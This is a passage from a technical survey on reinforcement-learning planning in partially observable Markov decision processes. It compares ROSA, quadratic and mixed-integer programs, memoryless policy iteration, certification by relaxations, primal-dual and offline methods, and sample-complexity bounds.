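| R | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.748 | 0.618 | 0.881 | 0.748 | 0.934 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.881 |

An agent that remembers its full history earns 1. The best fixed randomised policy earns about the same as the best fixed deterministic one, so in this example randomising does not make up for the lack of a clock.

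A longer period can be worse. A policy with period 3 also has period 6, but not period 4, so only multiples of a period are sure to do at least as well. In the alternation example, an agent with period 3 must play the same action twice in a row once per cycle, and its best deterministic policy earns 0.68, compared with 0.95 at period 2.

Sinha and Mahajan prove that randomising no longer helps if the rule may differ at every step. The rule for step t is used only once, so with the other rules fixed, R is linear in that rule's probabilities and some deterministic rule is at least as good as any randomised one. A fixed policy uses the same probabilities at every step, which makes R nonlinear in them, so the best probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

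Local optima remain even when the policy can vary over time. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* gives a method for problems with a fixed number of steps that improves a deterministic policy one time step at a time. The method never lowers the reward, but it can stop at different local optima depending on the order of the updates. In the version of the alternation example that rewards staying, changing the always-a2 policy's action at any single step lowers R, so this kind of search also stops there, at 0.76.

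### How much memory is enough

Some memories can replace the full history without any loss of reward. Sinha and Mahajan call a memory an information state if its content and the next action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of its next content, regardless of the rest of the history. Planning over the memory is then an ordinary MDP. In the alternation example, the last action is an information state from step 1 onwards.

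The belief, the probability of each state given the full history, always has the Markov property. But beliefs vary continuously, so the equivalent MDP generally has infinitely many states and its linear program has infinitely many unknowns.

With discounting, a policy with finite memory can perform arbitrarily close to the best history-based policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the best policy for T steps and then acts arbitrarily loses at most γᵀ. To keep the loss below 0.01, 44 steps are enough at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Storing the history directly is impractical, however, because 12 observations and 4 actions allow up to about 10⁷⁴ different histories over 44 steps.

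For the long-run average reward there is no such cut-off. *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) presents a proof, joint work with Krishnendu Chatterjee and Bruno Ziliotto, that a policy with finite memory can still come within any chosen margin of the best reward. Remembering only the most recent actions and observations is not always enough, however many are kept. No algorithm can calculate from the model how large the memory must be. A planner can try larger and larger memories, and if the best reward exceeds a target by the chosen margin, this search eventually finds a policy that beats the target, but if the best reward falls short of the target, the search never ends.

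## Solving the partially observable program and checking the answer

The planning problem for a memoryless agent has a linear objective, but its feasible set is curved and the problem can have several local optima. A solver can still find good policies, but meeting its stopping conditions no longer proves that a policy is optimal. The planner therefore has to choose a program and a solver, then check the answer separately.

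### ROSA step by step

In 2022, Müller and Montúfar published Reward Optimisation in State-Action space (ROSA), a four-step method that takes a known model and works only with the occupancy measure η.

1. Write one flow constraint for each state.
2. Write the sensor constraints derived earlier: the quadratic equations if observations are deterministic, or the polynomials of higher degree if they are noisy.
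3. Maximise ⟨r, η⟩ under these constraints and η ≥ 0 with a solver for nonlinear programs.
4. Divide η(s,a) by ρ(s) to get the effective policy τ, and solve βπ = τ for the policy π.

Their code covers deterministic observations. It is written in Julia with the modelling package JuMP and calls Ipopt, an open-source interior-point solver. A minimal version looks like this:

```julia
using JuMP, Ipopt
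m = Model(Ipopt.Optimizer)
@variable(m, η[1:nS, 1:nA] >= 0)
@expression(m, ρ[s=1:nS], sum(η[s,a] for a in 1:nA))
@constraint(m, [s=1:nS],
    ρ[s] - γ*sum(α[s,t,a]*η[t,a] for t in 1:nS, a in 1:nA) == (1-γ)*μ[s])
@constraint(m, [s in others, a in 1:nA-1],
    η[s,a]*ρ[ref[s]] == η[ref[s],a]*ρ[s])
@objective(m, Max, sum(r[s,a]*η[s,a] for s in 1:nS, a in 1:nA))
optimize!(m)
```

`ref[s]` is the reference state of the group that contains s, and `others` lists the non-reference states. `α[s,t,a]` is the probability of moving from t to s under action a.

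The blind alternation example makes a good first test, because the program should return the fair coin flip with R = 0.5.

Ipopt keeps every entry of η positive but satisfies the equations only as it converges. If a run stops early, its η may not correspond to any policy. A run that converges has usually found a local optimum.

ROSA has two practical advantages. The sensor constraints depend only on β, so changing γ, the rewards or the transitions affects only the linear part of the program. A cost limit adds one linear row, as in the fully observable case. The main drawbacks, as the derivation of the constraints showed, are that every state needs positive occupancy and that noisy sensors can produce polynomials of high degree.

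In their earlier paper, Müller and Montúfar solved two small examples in this way. Ipopt took 0.01 seconds to find the global optimum of 0.833 in their version of the noisy-sensor problem. The 13-cell maze took 0.03 seconds at γ = 0.999.

### The program over values

The main alternative is the quadratic program described earlier, whose unknowns are the policy π and its values V. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2007), in *Solving POMDPs Using Quadratically Constrained Linear Programs*, wrote it for agents with a small memory that has N possible contents, called nodes. The unknowns are the value of each node in each state and the probabilities x(q′,a,q,o) that an agent in node q takes action a and, if it then observes o, moves to node q′. Extra equations ensure that the choice of a does not depend on o, which the agent has not seen yet. With 20 states, 4 actions, 12 observations and 3 nodes,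 there are 60 values and 432 probabilities.

They motivate the program with the blind alternation problem, except that staying in the same state gives a reward of −1 instead of 0. An older method, bounded policy iteration, changes a node only if this does not lower the value in any state. Suppose it starts from always playing a1 at γ = 0.9, where V(s1) = −8 and V(s2) = −10. Playing a2 once is worth −8.2 in s1 and −6.2 in s2. This is much better in s2 but slightly worse in s1, so the method stops, although choosing between the actions with a fair coin flip is worth 0 in both states. In the quadratic program, the values change together with the policy, and the objective weights the states by the starting distribution, so a solver can move away from this policy.

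Like the program in η and π, this one works with any sensor and with unvisited states, and it also has memory built in. Adding a cost limit takes more computation than in ROSA, because each cost needs its own values and Bellman equations.

*Optimizing Fixed-Size Stochastic Controllers for POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2008) tested the program with a general-purpose solver on benchmarks with 36 to 870 states, starting from ten random policies each time. On Hallway, a navigation problem with 60 states, 12-node controllers reached an average value of 0.47 in 362 seconds. The best specialised methods, which plan over beliefs, reached 0.52 to 0.53, one of them in 2.4 seconds. On Tag, a pursuit problem with 870 states, the solver could handle only 2 nodes and reached −13.94, compared with the best result of −5.87. Fixing the action at each node in advance allowed 5 nodes and improved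 the value to −10.48. The program can therefore find compact policies for moderately large models, but it scales poorly with the number of nodes.

*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020) uses a similar program for models whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. It solves the program with the convex-concave procedure, which repeatedly replaces the non-convex parts with linear approximations.

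### Direct optimisation of softmax parameters

The simplest option is to compute R and its gradient exactly and adjust softmax parameters, one for each observation-action pair. There are no constraints, and every iterate is a valid policy, so the planner can stop at any time and use the result. The approach also works for policies too large for a table. However, as described earlier, the gradients become very uneven as γ approaches 1.

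In their ROSA experiments, Müller and Montúfar used L-BFGS instead of plain gradient ascent because it converged faster. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from successive gradients.

### A mixed-integer program

*Linear programming for Decision Processes with Partial Information* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2018) removes the products between policy and occupancy by introducing binary variables. Its problem has a fixed number of steps, and the policy may differ at each step, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

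At a given step, let w(s) be the probability of being in state s, let δ(a|o) be 1 if the agent plays a after seeing o and 0 otherwise, and let z(s,o,a) be the probability of that state, observation and action together. The exact relation is z(s,o,a) = δ(a|o) β(o|s) w(s). They replace it with three linear inequalities:

z(s,o,a) ≤ β(o|s) w(s)

z(s,o,a) ≤ δ(a|o)

z(s,o,a) ≥ β(o|s) w(s) + δ(a|o) − 1.

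The inequalities are exact for deterministic rules. If δ(a|o) = 1, the first and third force z to equal β(o|s) w(s), and if δ(a|o) = 0, the second forces z to be zero.

The inequalities are no longer exact if δ can be a fraction. For the blind alternation problem with w = (0.5, 0.5) and δ = 0.5 for both actions, they allow z = 0.5 for a1 in s1 and for a2 in s2. This solution alternates between the two actions, which a blind agent cannot do without a clock. Cohen and Parmentier prove that the relaxation with fractional δ always has the same optimal value as the fully observable problem.

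A branch-and-bound solver corrects this by setting some of the δ to 0 or 1 and solving the relaxation over the rest. Each such choice is a branch, and the relaxation gives an upper bound on the reward of any policy in it. The solver discards every branch whose bound is no higher than the reward of the best policy found so far. It therefore always has a policy and a proven limit on how much better any other policy could be. None of the other methods described so far provides such a limit.

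Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, ran the program on 28 small benchmarks with a 20-step horizon and a one-hour time limit. The commercial solver Gurobi solved 24 of them to proven optimality. The optimality gap on the other four was at most 0.7%. The running time depended on more than the number of states. A problem with 16 states took 14 seconds, but the 2-state tiger problem, in which an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, took 945 seconds.

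On 20 of the 28 benchmarks, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of an upper bound on what an agent with full memory could earn. Memoryless policies can also be used inside a larger method, in which the agent tracks its belief, solves a short-horizon memoryless problem from that belief, takes the first action and then solves again. This method performed about as well as a leading belief-based planner on most benchmarks and took at most about 0.6 seconds per decision.

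### Memoryless policy iteration

Roy van Zuijlen and Duarte Antunes, in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, adapt Howard's method to the same kind of policy: deterministic, with a separate rule for each step of a fixed horizon. For the current rules, a forward pass computes the probability of each state at each step, and a backward pass computes Qₜ(s,a), the expected remaining reward after playing a in s at step t. The value of an action after an observation is then

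Q̄ₜ(o,a) = Σₛ P(sₜ = s | oₜ = o) Qₜ(s,a).

The method picks the action with the largest Q̄ₜ(o,a) for each observation, but only at one step t. A change at step t alters the state probabilities at later steps and the values at earlier ones, so changing the policy at all steps at once could lower the reward.

They prove that sweeping forwards and then backwards through the steps, one at a time, takes the least computation. After improving step t, the planner has to compute only one new set of state probabilities to work on step t+1, or one new set of values to work on step t−1.

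Each update takes very little compute, and the method needs no outside solver. The main limitation is the horizon. At γ = 0.9999, keeping the truncation error below 1% of the reward range takes about 46,000 steps, each with its own rule. The horizon limits the mixed-integer program even more severely.

| Method | Policy it returns | Horizon | What holds when it converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA | Fixed, may randomise | Infinite | Usually a local optimum |
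| Program over values | Fixed, may randomise, can use memory | Infinite | Usually a local optimum |
| Softmax parameters | Fixed, may randomise | Infinite | The slope is close to zero |
| Mixed-integer program | Deterministic, changes with the step | Finite | Global optimum within a proven gap |
| Memoryless policy iteration | Deterministic, changes with the step | Finite | No change at a single step helps |

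### The maze experiments

Müller and Montúfar compared the three infinite-horizon methods on random mazes. Each maze is a square grid with side length 2n − 1 and 2n² − 1 open cells, for n from 2 to 10, so the largest has 199 states. The agent starts in a random cell, can move in four directions and sees only the eight cells around it. One random cell is the goal, which gives a reward equal to the number of states and sends the agent to a uniformly random cell.

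In the first experiment, γ was 0.9999. ROSA and the program over values, both using Ipopt, each solved 100 mazes of every size. The softmax method solved only 20 of each size because it was slow. The three methods achieved similar rewards, but the softmax method became inefficient even on mazes of moderate size, and the running time of the program over values grew much faster with the number of states than ROSA's.

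The second experiment used mazes with 49 states and varied γ. ROSA's running time stayed stable and even fell as γ approached 1. The program over values became unstable, and Ipopt failed to converge on about 15% of the problems with γ of at least 0.9999. The reward comparison excludes these failures, which makes the program over values look better than it is.

They do not explain why ROSA was more stable. One plausible reason is that its nonlinear constraints do not depend on γ, whereas those in the program over values are the Bellman equations, which do. As γ approaches 1, the normalised values of all states become nearly equal in these mazes, and the solver has to choose a policy based on tiny differences between them.

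The experiments support ROSA, but only on a single family of tasks. Because the goal sends the agent to a random cell, a sensible policy keeps revisiting the whole maze, and the long-run average is well behaved. ROSA could find it much harder to solve a model in which the agent can get trapped in one part of the state space. The sensors were also deterministic, the models were exact, and 199 states is a small number. The softmax method did not use a natural gradient, which is the standard remedy for slow progress near γ = 1. All three methods are local, so they could have reached similar rewards by stopping at equally poor policies rather than at the global optimum.

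### A later test on random models

Van Zuijlen and Antunes included both the polynomial program of Müller and Montúfar and the mixed-integer program in their 2025 comparison. They used random models with 20 states, a horizon of 5 steps, and as many observations as actions. The table gives the expected total reward for some of the sizes.

| Observations and actions | Policy iteration | Policy gradient | Mixed-integer program | Polynomial program |
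|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2125 | 3.2125 | 3.2125 | 3.2125 |
| 3 | 3.2140 | 3.2140 | 3.1284 | 3.2133 |
| 5 | 3.4920 | 3.4920 | – | 3.4866 |
| 8 | 3.6338 | 3.6338 | – | 3.6338 |
| 10 | 3.6378 | 3.6378 | – | 3.6360 |

Policy iteration was by far the fastest method. At sizes 2 and 3, an exhaustive search confirmed that its policy was the best deterministic one. The polynomial program's result was never more than 0.16% worse, and the program ran without problems up to size 16. The mixed-integer program required too much computation beyond size 3.

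At size 3, the mixed-integer result fell 2.7% short of the exhaustive search, which is odd because an exact method should match it. The shortfall may arise because Cohen and Parmentier's formulation makes the first action independent of the first observation, which would put it at a disadvantage here.

On larger models, they compared policy iteration only with policy gradient. With 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, both methods reached the same local optimum, but policy iteration took 0.7 seconds and policy gradient took 516 seconds. Policy iteration took 15 seconds on a model with 500 states, 100 observations, 100 actions and 50 steps.

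These results clearly favour policy iteration for short horizons, but they are weaker evidence about ROSA. The test solved the polynomial program with sequential quadratic programming instead of Ipopt, and with a horizon of 5 steps it did not test stability near γ = 1, which was ROSA's main advantage in the mazes. Random transitions also tend to mix the states quickly, so randomly generated models are less likely to contain the long detours and dead ends of a maze.

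### Checking the constraints

A converged run can still give a wrong answer. The flow constraints need tight tolerances near γ = 1, as they do in the fully observable program. The quadratic equations need a separate check, because their residuals can be misleadingly small. For a state s and its reference state s₀,

η(s₀,a) ρ(s) − η(s,a) ρ(s₀) = ρ(s₀) ρ(s) [τ(a|s₀) − τ(a|s)].

The residual is the difference in action probabilities between two states that look alike, multiplied by the occupancies of both states. With 199 states, a typical occupancy is 0.005, so a residual of 10⁻⁸ allows the probabilities to differ by 0.0004, which is harmless. However, at γ = 0.9999 with a uniform start, an occupancy can be as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷. If both states are that rare, the residual stays below 10⁻¹² even if the agent acts completely differently in them. The planner should therefore compare τ(a|s) directly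 between all states that look alike, and be suspicious of any large difference in a rarely visited state.

### Evaluating the recovered policy

If the probabilities differ slightly within a group, the planner has to combine them. A good choice is

π(a|o) = Σ η(s,a) / Σ ρ(s), with both sums over the states that produce o.

This weights each state by the time the agent spends there, whereas the pseudo-inverse of β gives every state in the group the same weight, including states with unreliable ratios. The two methods agree when the constraints hold exactly. With a noisy sensor, the recovered π can have slightly negative entries. The planner should set these to zero, then rescale the rest to sum to one.

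The next step is to compute the reward of π from scratch by forming τ = βπ, solving the flow constraints for this policy's ρ, which is one linear system, and summing ρ(s) τ(a|s) r(s,a) over states and actions. This gives the policy's actual reward in the model, even if the solver's objective is wrong. If it is lower than the solver's objective, the gap probably comes from the solver's tolerances or an error in the code.

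Müller and Montúfar's solution for the maze with 13 cells contains an error of this kind. They print the η that Ipopt found and the recovered policy. Under η, the agent moves right about 57% of the time in cells 2, 4, 9 and 10, which look alike, and about 39% in cells 3 and 8, which form another group. The printed policy has 53% and 48%. These are exactly the averages that result from swapping cells 8 and 9 between the groups, and the printed quadratic equations contain the same swap. The long-run reward is about 0.0328 per step for η and 0.0322 for the printed policy. The loss is less than 2%, which is easy to overlook without a second evaluation.

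### Testing for local optimality and restarting

One more linear system gives V for the recovered policy, and from it Q(s,a). For each observation o and action a, compute

Σₛ ρ(s) β(o|s) Q(s,a).

At a local optimum, every action the agent uses after o has the largest sum. Otherwise, shifting a little probability to an action with a larger sum would raise R.

This test cannot detect a better policy further away. In the version of the alternation example that rewards staying, the policy that always plays a2 earns 0.76. Its sums are 7.96 for a2 and 6.53 for a1, so it passes the test. However, always playing a1 earns 0.95.

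The usual remedy is to run the solver from many starting points. For ROSA, drawing a random memoryless policy and solving for its η gives a starting point that satisfies all the constraints. If a run finds the best policy with probability w, k independent runs all miss it with probability (1−w)ᵏ. In the staying example, w is about 56% for gradient ascent from a uniformly random start, so five runs all fail with probability below 2%. If w is only 5%, it takes 90 runs to find the best policy with 99% probability. In practice, w is unknown, so agreement among a hundred runs is evidence that they found the best policy, but doesn't prove it.

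It also helps to start ROSA from the result of another method, either softmax optimisation or, if the model is small enough, a search through the deterministic memoryless policies for the best one.

### Upper bounds

The optimum of the fully observable linear program is an upper bound on the reward of every memoryless policy, and it takes almost no extra work to compute. If the recovered policy reaches this bound, it is globally optimal. This happens in the staying example, where the bound and the policy's reward are both 0.95.

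The bound is often too loose to help. An agent that sees its position in the 13-cell maze reaches the goal every 9.5 steps on average and earns about 0.105, more than three times the reward of the solution that Ipopt found. The solver's error is at most this gap, but most or all of the gap may arise because the agent in the partially observable problem cannot see the state.

Cohen and Parmentier provide a tighter bound. Once the previous state, the previous action and the current observation are known, the current action gives no further information about the current state. They express this as linear equations and add them to the relaxation of their mixed-integer program. For discounted problems, they apply the relaxation to the first T steps and use the fully observable value for the remaining steps. The bound holds for agents with full memory, and so for memoryless ones too, and it never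 gets worse as T grows.

With γ = 0.95 and T = 100, the extra equations lowered the bound by more than half on the tiger problem but did not lower it on six of the 28 benchmarks. They also make the program larger, adding 6,400 variables per step for a problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 12 deterministic observations.

In the blind alternation example, the best memoryless policy earns 0.5, but no bound of this type can confirm that this is the best. An agent with memory earns 0.95, so the bound is at least 0.95.

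### Proving global optimality

Moment relaxations can close such gaps. They replace each product of two unknowns with a new variable and require the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every true set of products satisfies. The resulting problem is convex, and its optimum is an upper bound on the original optimum. Higher orders of the relaxation include products of more unknowns and give tighter bounds. Müller and Montúfar used the dual version, which searches for sums of squares, to prove that 0.833 was optimal in their noisy-sensor example.

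In the blind alternation example, the constraints reduce to R = 0.5 − 180 d², where d = η(s1,a1) − η(s2,a2). Replacing d² with a new variable D and requiring D ≥ d² gives R = 0.5 − 180 D. Since D cannot be negative, R is at most 0.5, which proves that the coin flip is optimal. In the staying version, the same replacement gives R = 0.45 + 162 D + 1.9 d, and D also needs an upper limit. Since d lies between −0.05 and 0.05, D is at most 0.0025, and R is at most 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.095 = 0.95. The best policy achieves this reward, so 0.76 is not the optimum.

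The matrices grow quickly with the number of unknowns and the order of the relaxation:

| Model | Unknowns in η | Matrix side, order 1 | Matrix side, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation example | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 states, 4 actions | 80 | 81 | 3,321 |
| Largest maze, 199 states | 796 | 797 | 318,003 |

Using the flow constraints to eliminate unknowns helps somewhat, but order 2 is already very demanding for the 20-state model unless we exploit further structure.

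Another option is to find every critical point and keep the best. In *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems*, Dressler and colleagues do this for deterministic observations using numerical algebra. They solve the optimality conditions on each face of the feasible set, then use a convex relaxation to certify the best solution. On some problems, their method found better solutions than Ipopt or a moment relaxation.

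Montúfar and Rauh's bound on how many actions an agent needs after each observation reduces the number of faces to search, from 171 million to 960,000 in the 13-cell maze. The number of critical points is the greater obstacle. For a blind agent in a model with five states and three actions, the upper bound on this number is 9,411. For 20 states, 4 actions and 12 observations, it is about 2 × 10²³ for the interior of the feasible set alone. The true number may be far smaller, but the method is realistic only for very small models.

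Branch and bound also works directly on the quadratic programs. The solver splits the range of each variable into smaller intervals and bounds every product xy on each piece with linear inequalities like those in the mixed-integer program. The largest error of these bounds is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so halving both intervals divides the error by four. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with each variable the solver has to split. Splitting each of the 36 free parameters of the model with 20 states once would give 69 billion pieces.

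In 2008 Amato and colleagues thought it unlikely that the global solvers of the time could handle even small POMDPs in their formulation. By 2022, Cohen and Parmentier could solve the quadratic version of their 20-step memoryless problem to proven optimality with Gurobi on 23 of the 28 benchmarks within an hour. The quadratic version was usually slower than the mixed-integer one, taking 2,530 seconds on the tiger problem instead of 945. A benchmark with 39 states still had a gap of 0.3% after an hour, which is good enough for most purposes. These problems had short horizons, however, and optimising a fixed policy at γ = 0.9999 is a different problem because a single rule affects every step.

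## When the model is unknown or too large to write down

Every program so far takes the transition probabilities as given and has at least one variable per state-action pair. Policy gradient methods need neither, because they can estimate the gradient from recorded or simulated steps, and the policy can be a neural network that covers far more states than anyone could list. This is the main objection to comparing the two approaches on small tabular problems, since nobody can write down the linear program for the problems where people most often use policy gradients.

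The linear program has forms that work from samples and with far fewer unknowns, which answer much of this objection. In the worst case, however, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows with the effective horizon.

### The linear program as a saddle point

The formula for R behind the dual program holds only if η satisfies the flow constraints. Without that condition, its right-hand side is the Lagrangian:

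L(η,V) = (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s) + Σ₍s,a₎ η(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ α(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ].

Suppose one player picks η ≥ 0 to maximise L, and an opponent then picks V to minimise it. If η violates the flow constraint at some state s, the opponent can push L down without limit by choosing an extreme V(s). If η satisfies every flow constraint, L equals ⟨r, η⟩ for any V. The first player's best choice therefore solves the linear program. If the opponent moves first, the game gives the dual program. The two solutions together form a saddle point of L.

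The transition probabilities enter L linearly, so sampled transitions can stand in for them. Keep η normalised to sum to one. To estimate the slope of L in V, draw a starting state s₀ from μ, a pair (s,a) from η and a next state s′ from α(·|s,a). Then take a vector of zeros and add 1−γ at s₀, γ at s′ and −1 at s. The expected value of its entry for a state x is

(1−γ) μ(x) + γ Σ₍s,a₎ α(x|s,a) η(s,a) − ρ(x),

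which is exactly the slope. For the slope in η(s,a), a single sampled next state gives the unbiased estimate r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s). Bellman's equation lacks this property because of its maximum. If two actions are both worth 0, and a noisy estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger of the two estimates is 0.5 on average.

Primal-dual methods take small steps up in η and down in V. The simplest version is unstable. On the function L = xy, simultaneous steps of size h each multiply the distance from the saddle point by √(1+h²), so the iterates spiral outwards unless one averages them or corrects the steps. *On Sample Complexity of Projection-Free Primal-Dual Methods for Learning Mixture Policies* (2019) warns that the multipliers can also become arbitrarily large, which makes the gradients large too. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Q-Learning* (2018) prevents this by confining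 the values and multipliers to bounded sets. The bounds are proportional to 1/(1−γ), so the region to search still grows with the horizon.

General theorems about stochastic saddle-point methods do not determine how many samples this takes. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) explains that they do not apply directly to discounted MDPs, and proves convergence separately. An earlier primal-dual method by the same author, which sampled state-action pairs uniformly, had a sample bound proportional to |S|^4.5 |A|/ε². With 20 states, |S|^4.5 |A| is about 36,000 times |S||A|, the corresponding factor in today's best bounds.

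### Fewer unknowns through features

Sampling removes the need for a model but still requires a table of values. The standard remedy is approximate linear programming, which Daniela Pucci de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy analysed in 2003. This method writes V as a weighted sum of a few chosen functions of the state, called features, and solves the value program for the weights.

In terms of η, this relaxes the flow constraints. There is one equation per feature instead of one per state, and each requires only that the violations, weighted by that feature, sum to zero. The optimum therefore cannot fall, and it remains an upper bound on R.

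How far the bound on R rises depends on the features. Suppose they include a constant and some combination of them lies within e of V* in every state. Raising that combination by e(1+γ)/(1−γ) makes it satisfy every constraint, and it then lies at most 2e/(1−γ) above V*. Multiplying by 1−γ shows that the bound on R is too high by at most 2e. This guarantee can be weak, because e is an error in the raw values, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, features accurate to 1% of that range guarantee only that the bound is too high by at most 2, although R never exceeds 1.

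In the version of the alternation example that rewards staying, with γ = 0.9, V* is 9 in s1 and 10 in s2. If the only feature is a constant, the program returns V = 10 in both states and a bound of 1, while the true optimum is 0.95. The equivalent program over η has only the constraint that η sums to one, so it puts all the weight on staying in s2, regardless of where the process starts. An agent that picks the best action under V = 10 stays in its starting state and earns 0.9.

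The loss of such a policy is at most Σ ρ(s)(V(s) − V*(s)), where ρ is the policy's state occupancy. But the program minimises the error weighted by the starting distribution, so the approximation can be poor in states the policy visits later even if it is good in the starting states.

The value program still has one inequality per state-action pair. In a second paper, de Farias and Van Roy showed that a random sample of the inequalities can be enough, and that the sample need not grow with the number of states. The best sampling distribution depends on the optimal policy, so in practice one has to guess the distribution. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* uses features for η instead of V, and aims to find a policy nearly as good as the best one those features can represent.

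### First-order solvers

Sometimes the model is known but very large. With 10 million states, 4 actions and 10 possible next states per state-action pair, the linear program has 40 million unknowns and at most 440 million non-zero coefficients. These fit in memory, but the linear systems that an interior-point method solves may not.

First-order solvers avoid linear systems by working on the saddle point. Let A be the matrix of the flow constraints and b the vector (1−γ)μ. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method repeats two updates:

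η⁺ = max(0, η + h₁ (r − AᵀV))

V⁺ = V + h₂ (A(2η⁺ − η) − b).

Using 2η⁺ − η instead of η⁺ stops the spiralling. Each iteration requires one multiplication by A and one by its transpose.

David Applegate and colleagues at Google introduced PDLP, a widely used solver of this type, in 2021. In tests published in 2025, they ran it on eleven programs with 125 million to 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients. PDLP brought eight within 1% of the optimum in at most six days on one machine. Gurobi's interior-point method solved three and exceeded the one-terabyte memory limit on the others.

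A 1% gap is sometimes too coarse for planning, and tolerances have to tighten as γ approaches 1, where first-order methods are weakest. Value iteration also needs only one multiplication by the transition matrix per sweep, so a first-order solver is most useful when the problem has cost limits, which value iteration cannot handle.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital or a warehouse may have records of past decisions but no simulator. Let d(s,a) be the share of the records that belong to each pair, and write η(s,a) = w(s,a) d(s,a). The ratio w says how much more often the new policy visits a pair than the records do. The Lagrangian becomes

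L = (1−γ) E[V(s₀)] + E[ w(s,a) (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) ],

where the second expectation is an average over the recorded transitions. The first needs only a sample of starting states. DualDICE, a 2019 method by Ofir Nachum and colleagues, estimates such ratios for a given policy without knowing which policy produced the data.

The older approach reweights whole trajectories by how much more likely they are under the new policy. Suppose the data in the alternation example come from an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step. The weight of an alternating trajectory then doubles with each step and exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps, whereas the occupancy ratio is 2 on state-action pairs that change state and 0 on the others at any horizon.

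This works only if the records cover what the new policy does. If they come from an agent that always played a1, they contain no example of a2 in s2, so reweighting them cannot show what that action earns. Rare pairs cause almost as much trouble. If only 5% of the records change state, w is 20 on those pairs, and 1,000 records contain about 50 useful ones. In large problems w and V are usually neural networks, so L is no longer linear in the unknowns and the guarantees of the linear program no longer hold. Milosevic and Scherf note that objectives nonlinear in η still lack, among other things, scalable methods for fixed datasets.

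### The horizon returns as a sample count

The leaving example shows why the planner needs more data as γ rises. The agent earns 1 per step until it leaves s1 for good. This time the environment sets the leaving probability p, and the planner has to estimate it by trying the action N times. Let the true value be p = 1−γ, which gives R = 1/(1+γ), or about 0.5.

At γ = 0.9999, an experimenter who tries the action 10,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no departure at all. The estimated model then has p = 0 and R = 1, twice the true value. In general the standard error of the estimate of p is about √((1−γ)/N), and the slope of R in p is about 1/(4(1−γ)) near the true value. Multiplying them gives an error in R of about 1/(4√((1−γ)N)). To bring it down to 0.01, the experimenter needs:

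| γ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries of this one action | 5,600 | 62,000 | 620,000 | 6.2 million |

Better optimisation cannot reduce the numbers in the table, because the difficulty is statistical and the data do not yet distinguish a good model from a bad one. Linear programming and natural gradients address poor conditioning, which is a computational problem. Graur and colleagues assume explicit access to the model, which is why some of their running times grow only with the logarithm of the horizon.

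### Upper and lower bounds

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied a learner that can request a sampled next state for any pair. Let m be the number of state-action pairs, ε the error in the raw discounted reward and δ the allowed probability of failure. They proved that value iteration on the estimated model needs on the order of

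m log(m/δ) / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

samples to estimate the optimal value of every pair, and presented a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm. If we measure the error in R instead, (1−γ)³ becomes 1−γ, which matches the table.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in the proof of the lower bound in the 2013 journal version. The proof assumes that the estimate for a pair depends only on samples from that pair, but in its hard examples the pairs share a parameter, so samples from one give information about another. It also treats the errors at different pairs as independent given the number of samples from each, which can fail if the learner decides where to sample as it goes.

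The dependence on the horizon cannot be avoided. In 2020 Feng and colleagues proved a lower bound of order m log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²), even for learners that adapt their sampling. Zurek and Chen proved the full version, with log(m/δ), for learners that fix their sample sizes in advance. Their hard models consist of many copies of the leaving example, in which one action in one state keeps the process there slightly longer than the rest do, and the learner has to find that action.

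They also prove a matching upper bound for the most obvious method, which is to estimate the transition probabilities by counting and then solve the estimated MDP with any solver, including a linear program. With N samples per pair, it is enough for the policy's R in the estimated model to be within 1/N of the optimum from every starting state.

Such proofs are difficult because the same samples determine both the estimated probabilities and the values they multiply. Earlier analyses removed this dependence by replacing the value of one state with a fixed number, then checked a fine grid of such numbers, which left extra logarithms in the bound. Zurek and Chen show that the quantity they need to control increases with the fixed number, so they only have to check two endpoints.

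The bounds match up to constants, but the constants are far apart. For 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in R and a 5% chance of failure, the lower bound is about 6,000 samples in total and the upper bound about 1.1 trillion. The bounds show how the number of samples needed scales, but the gap between them is too wide for planning an experiment.

### When a long horizon costs little

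The horizon matters in the worst case because a mistake can have permanent consequences. In the alternation example, the agent can get from any state to the other in one step, so a mistake loses little reward at any γ. Zurek and Chen give a sharper discounted bound that reflects this, replacing one factor of 1/(1−γ) with the span of V*, the difference between its largest and smallest entries. When accuracy is measured in R, the number of samples is then proportional to the span rather than the horizon.

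This leads to their results for the long-run average reward. Let H be an upper bound on the span of h, the relative values of the states in the average-reward program. The diameter D is the longest expected time that getting from one state to another takes under the quickest policy for that trip. The span of h is never larger than D. With ε now the error in the average reward, and leaving out constants:

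| Result | Samples | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the model, solve with a tuned γ | m H log(m/δ)/ε² | H is known |
| Estimate the model, solve at γ = 1 | m D log(m/δ)/ε² | Every state can reach every other |
| Lower bound, sample sizes fixed in advance | m D log(m/δ)/ε² | – |

The tuned effective horizon is √(NH/log(8m/δ)), so a planner with four times the data should use a horizon twice as long. A horizon longer than the tuned one would amplify the sampling error, and a shorter one would make the discounted reward a poor approximation of the average reward.

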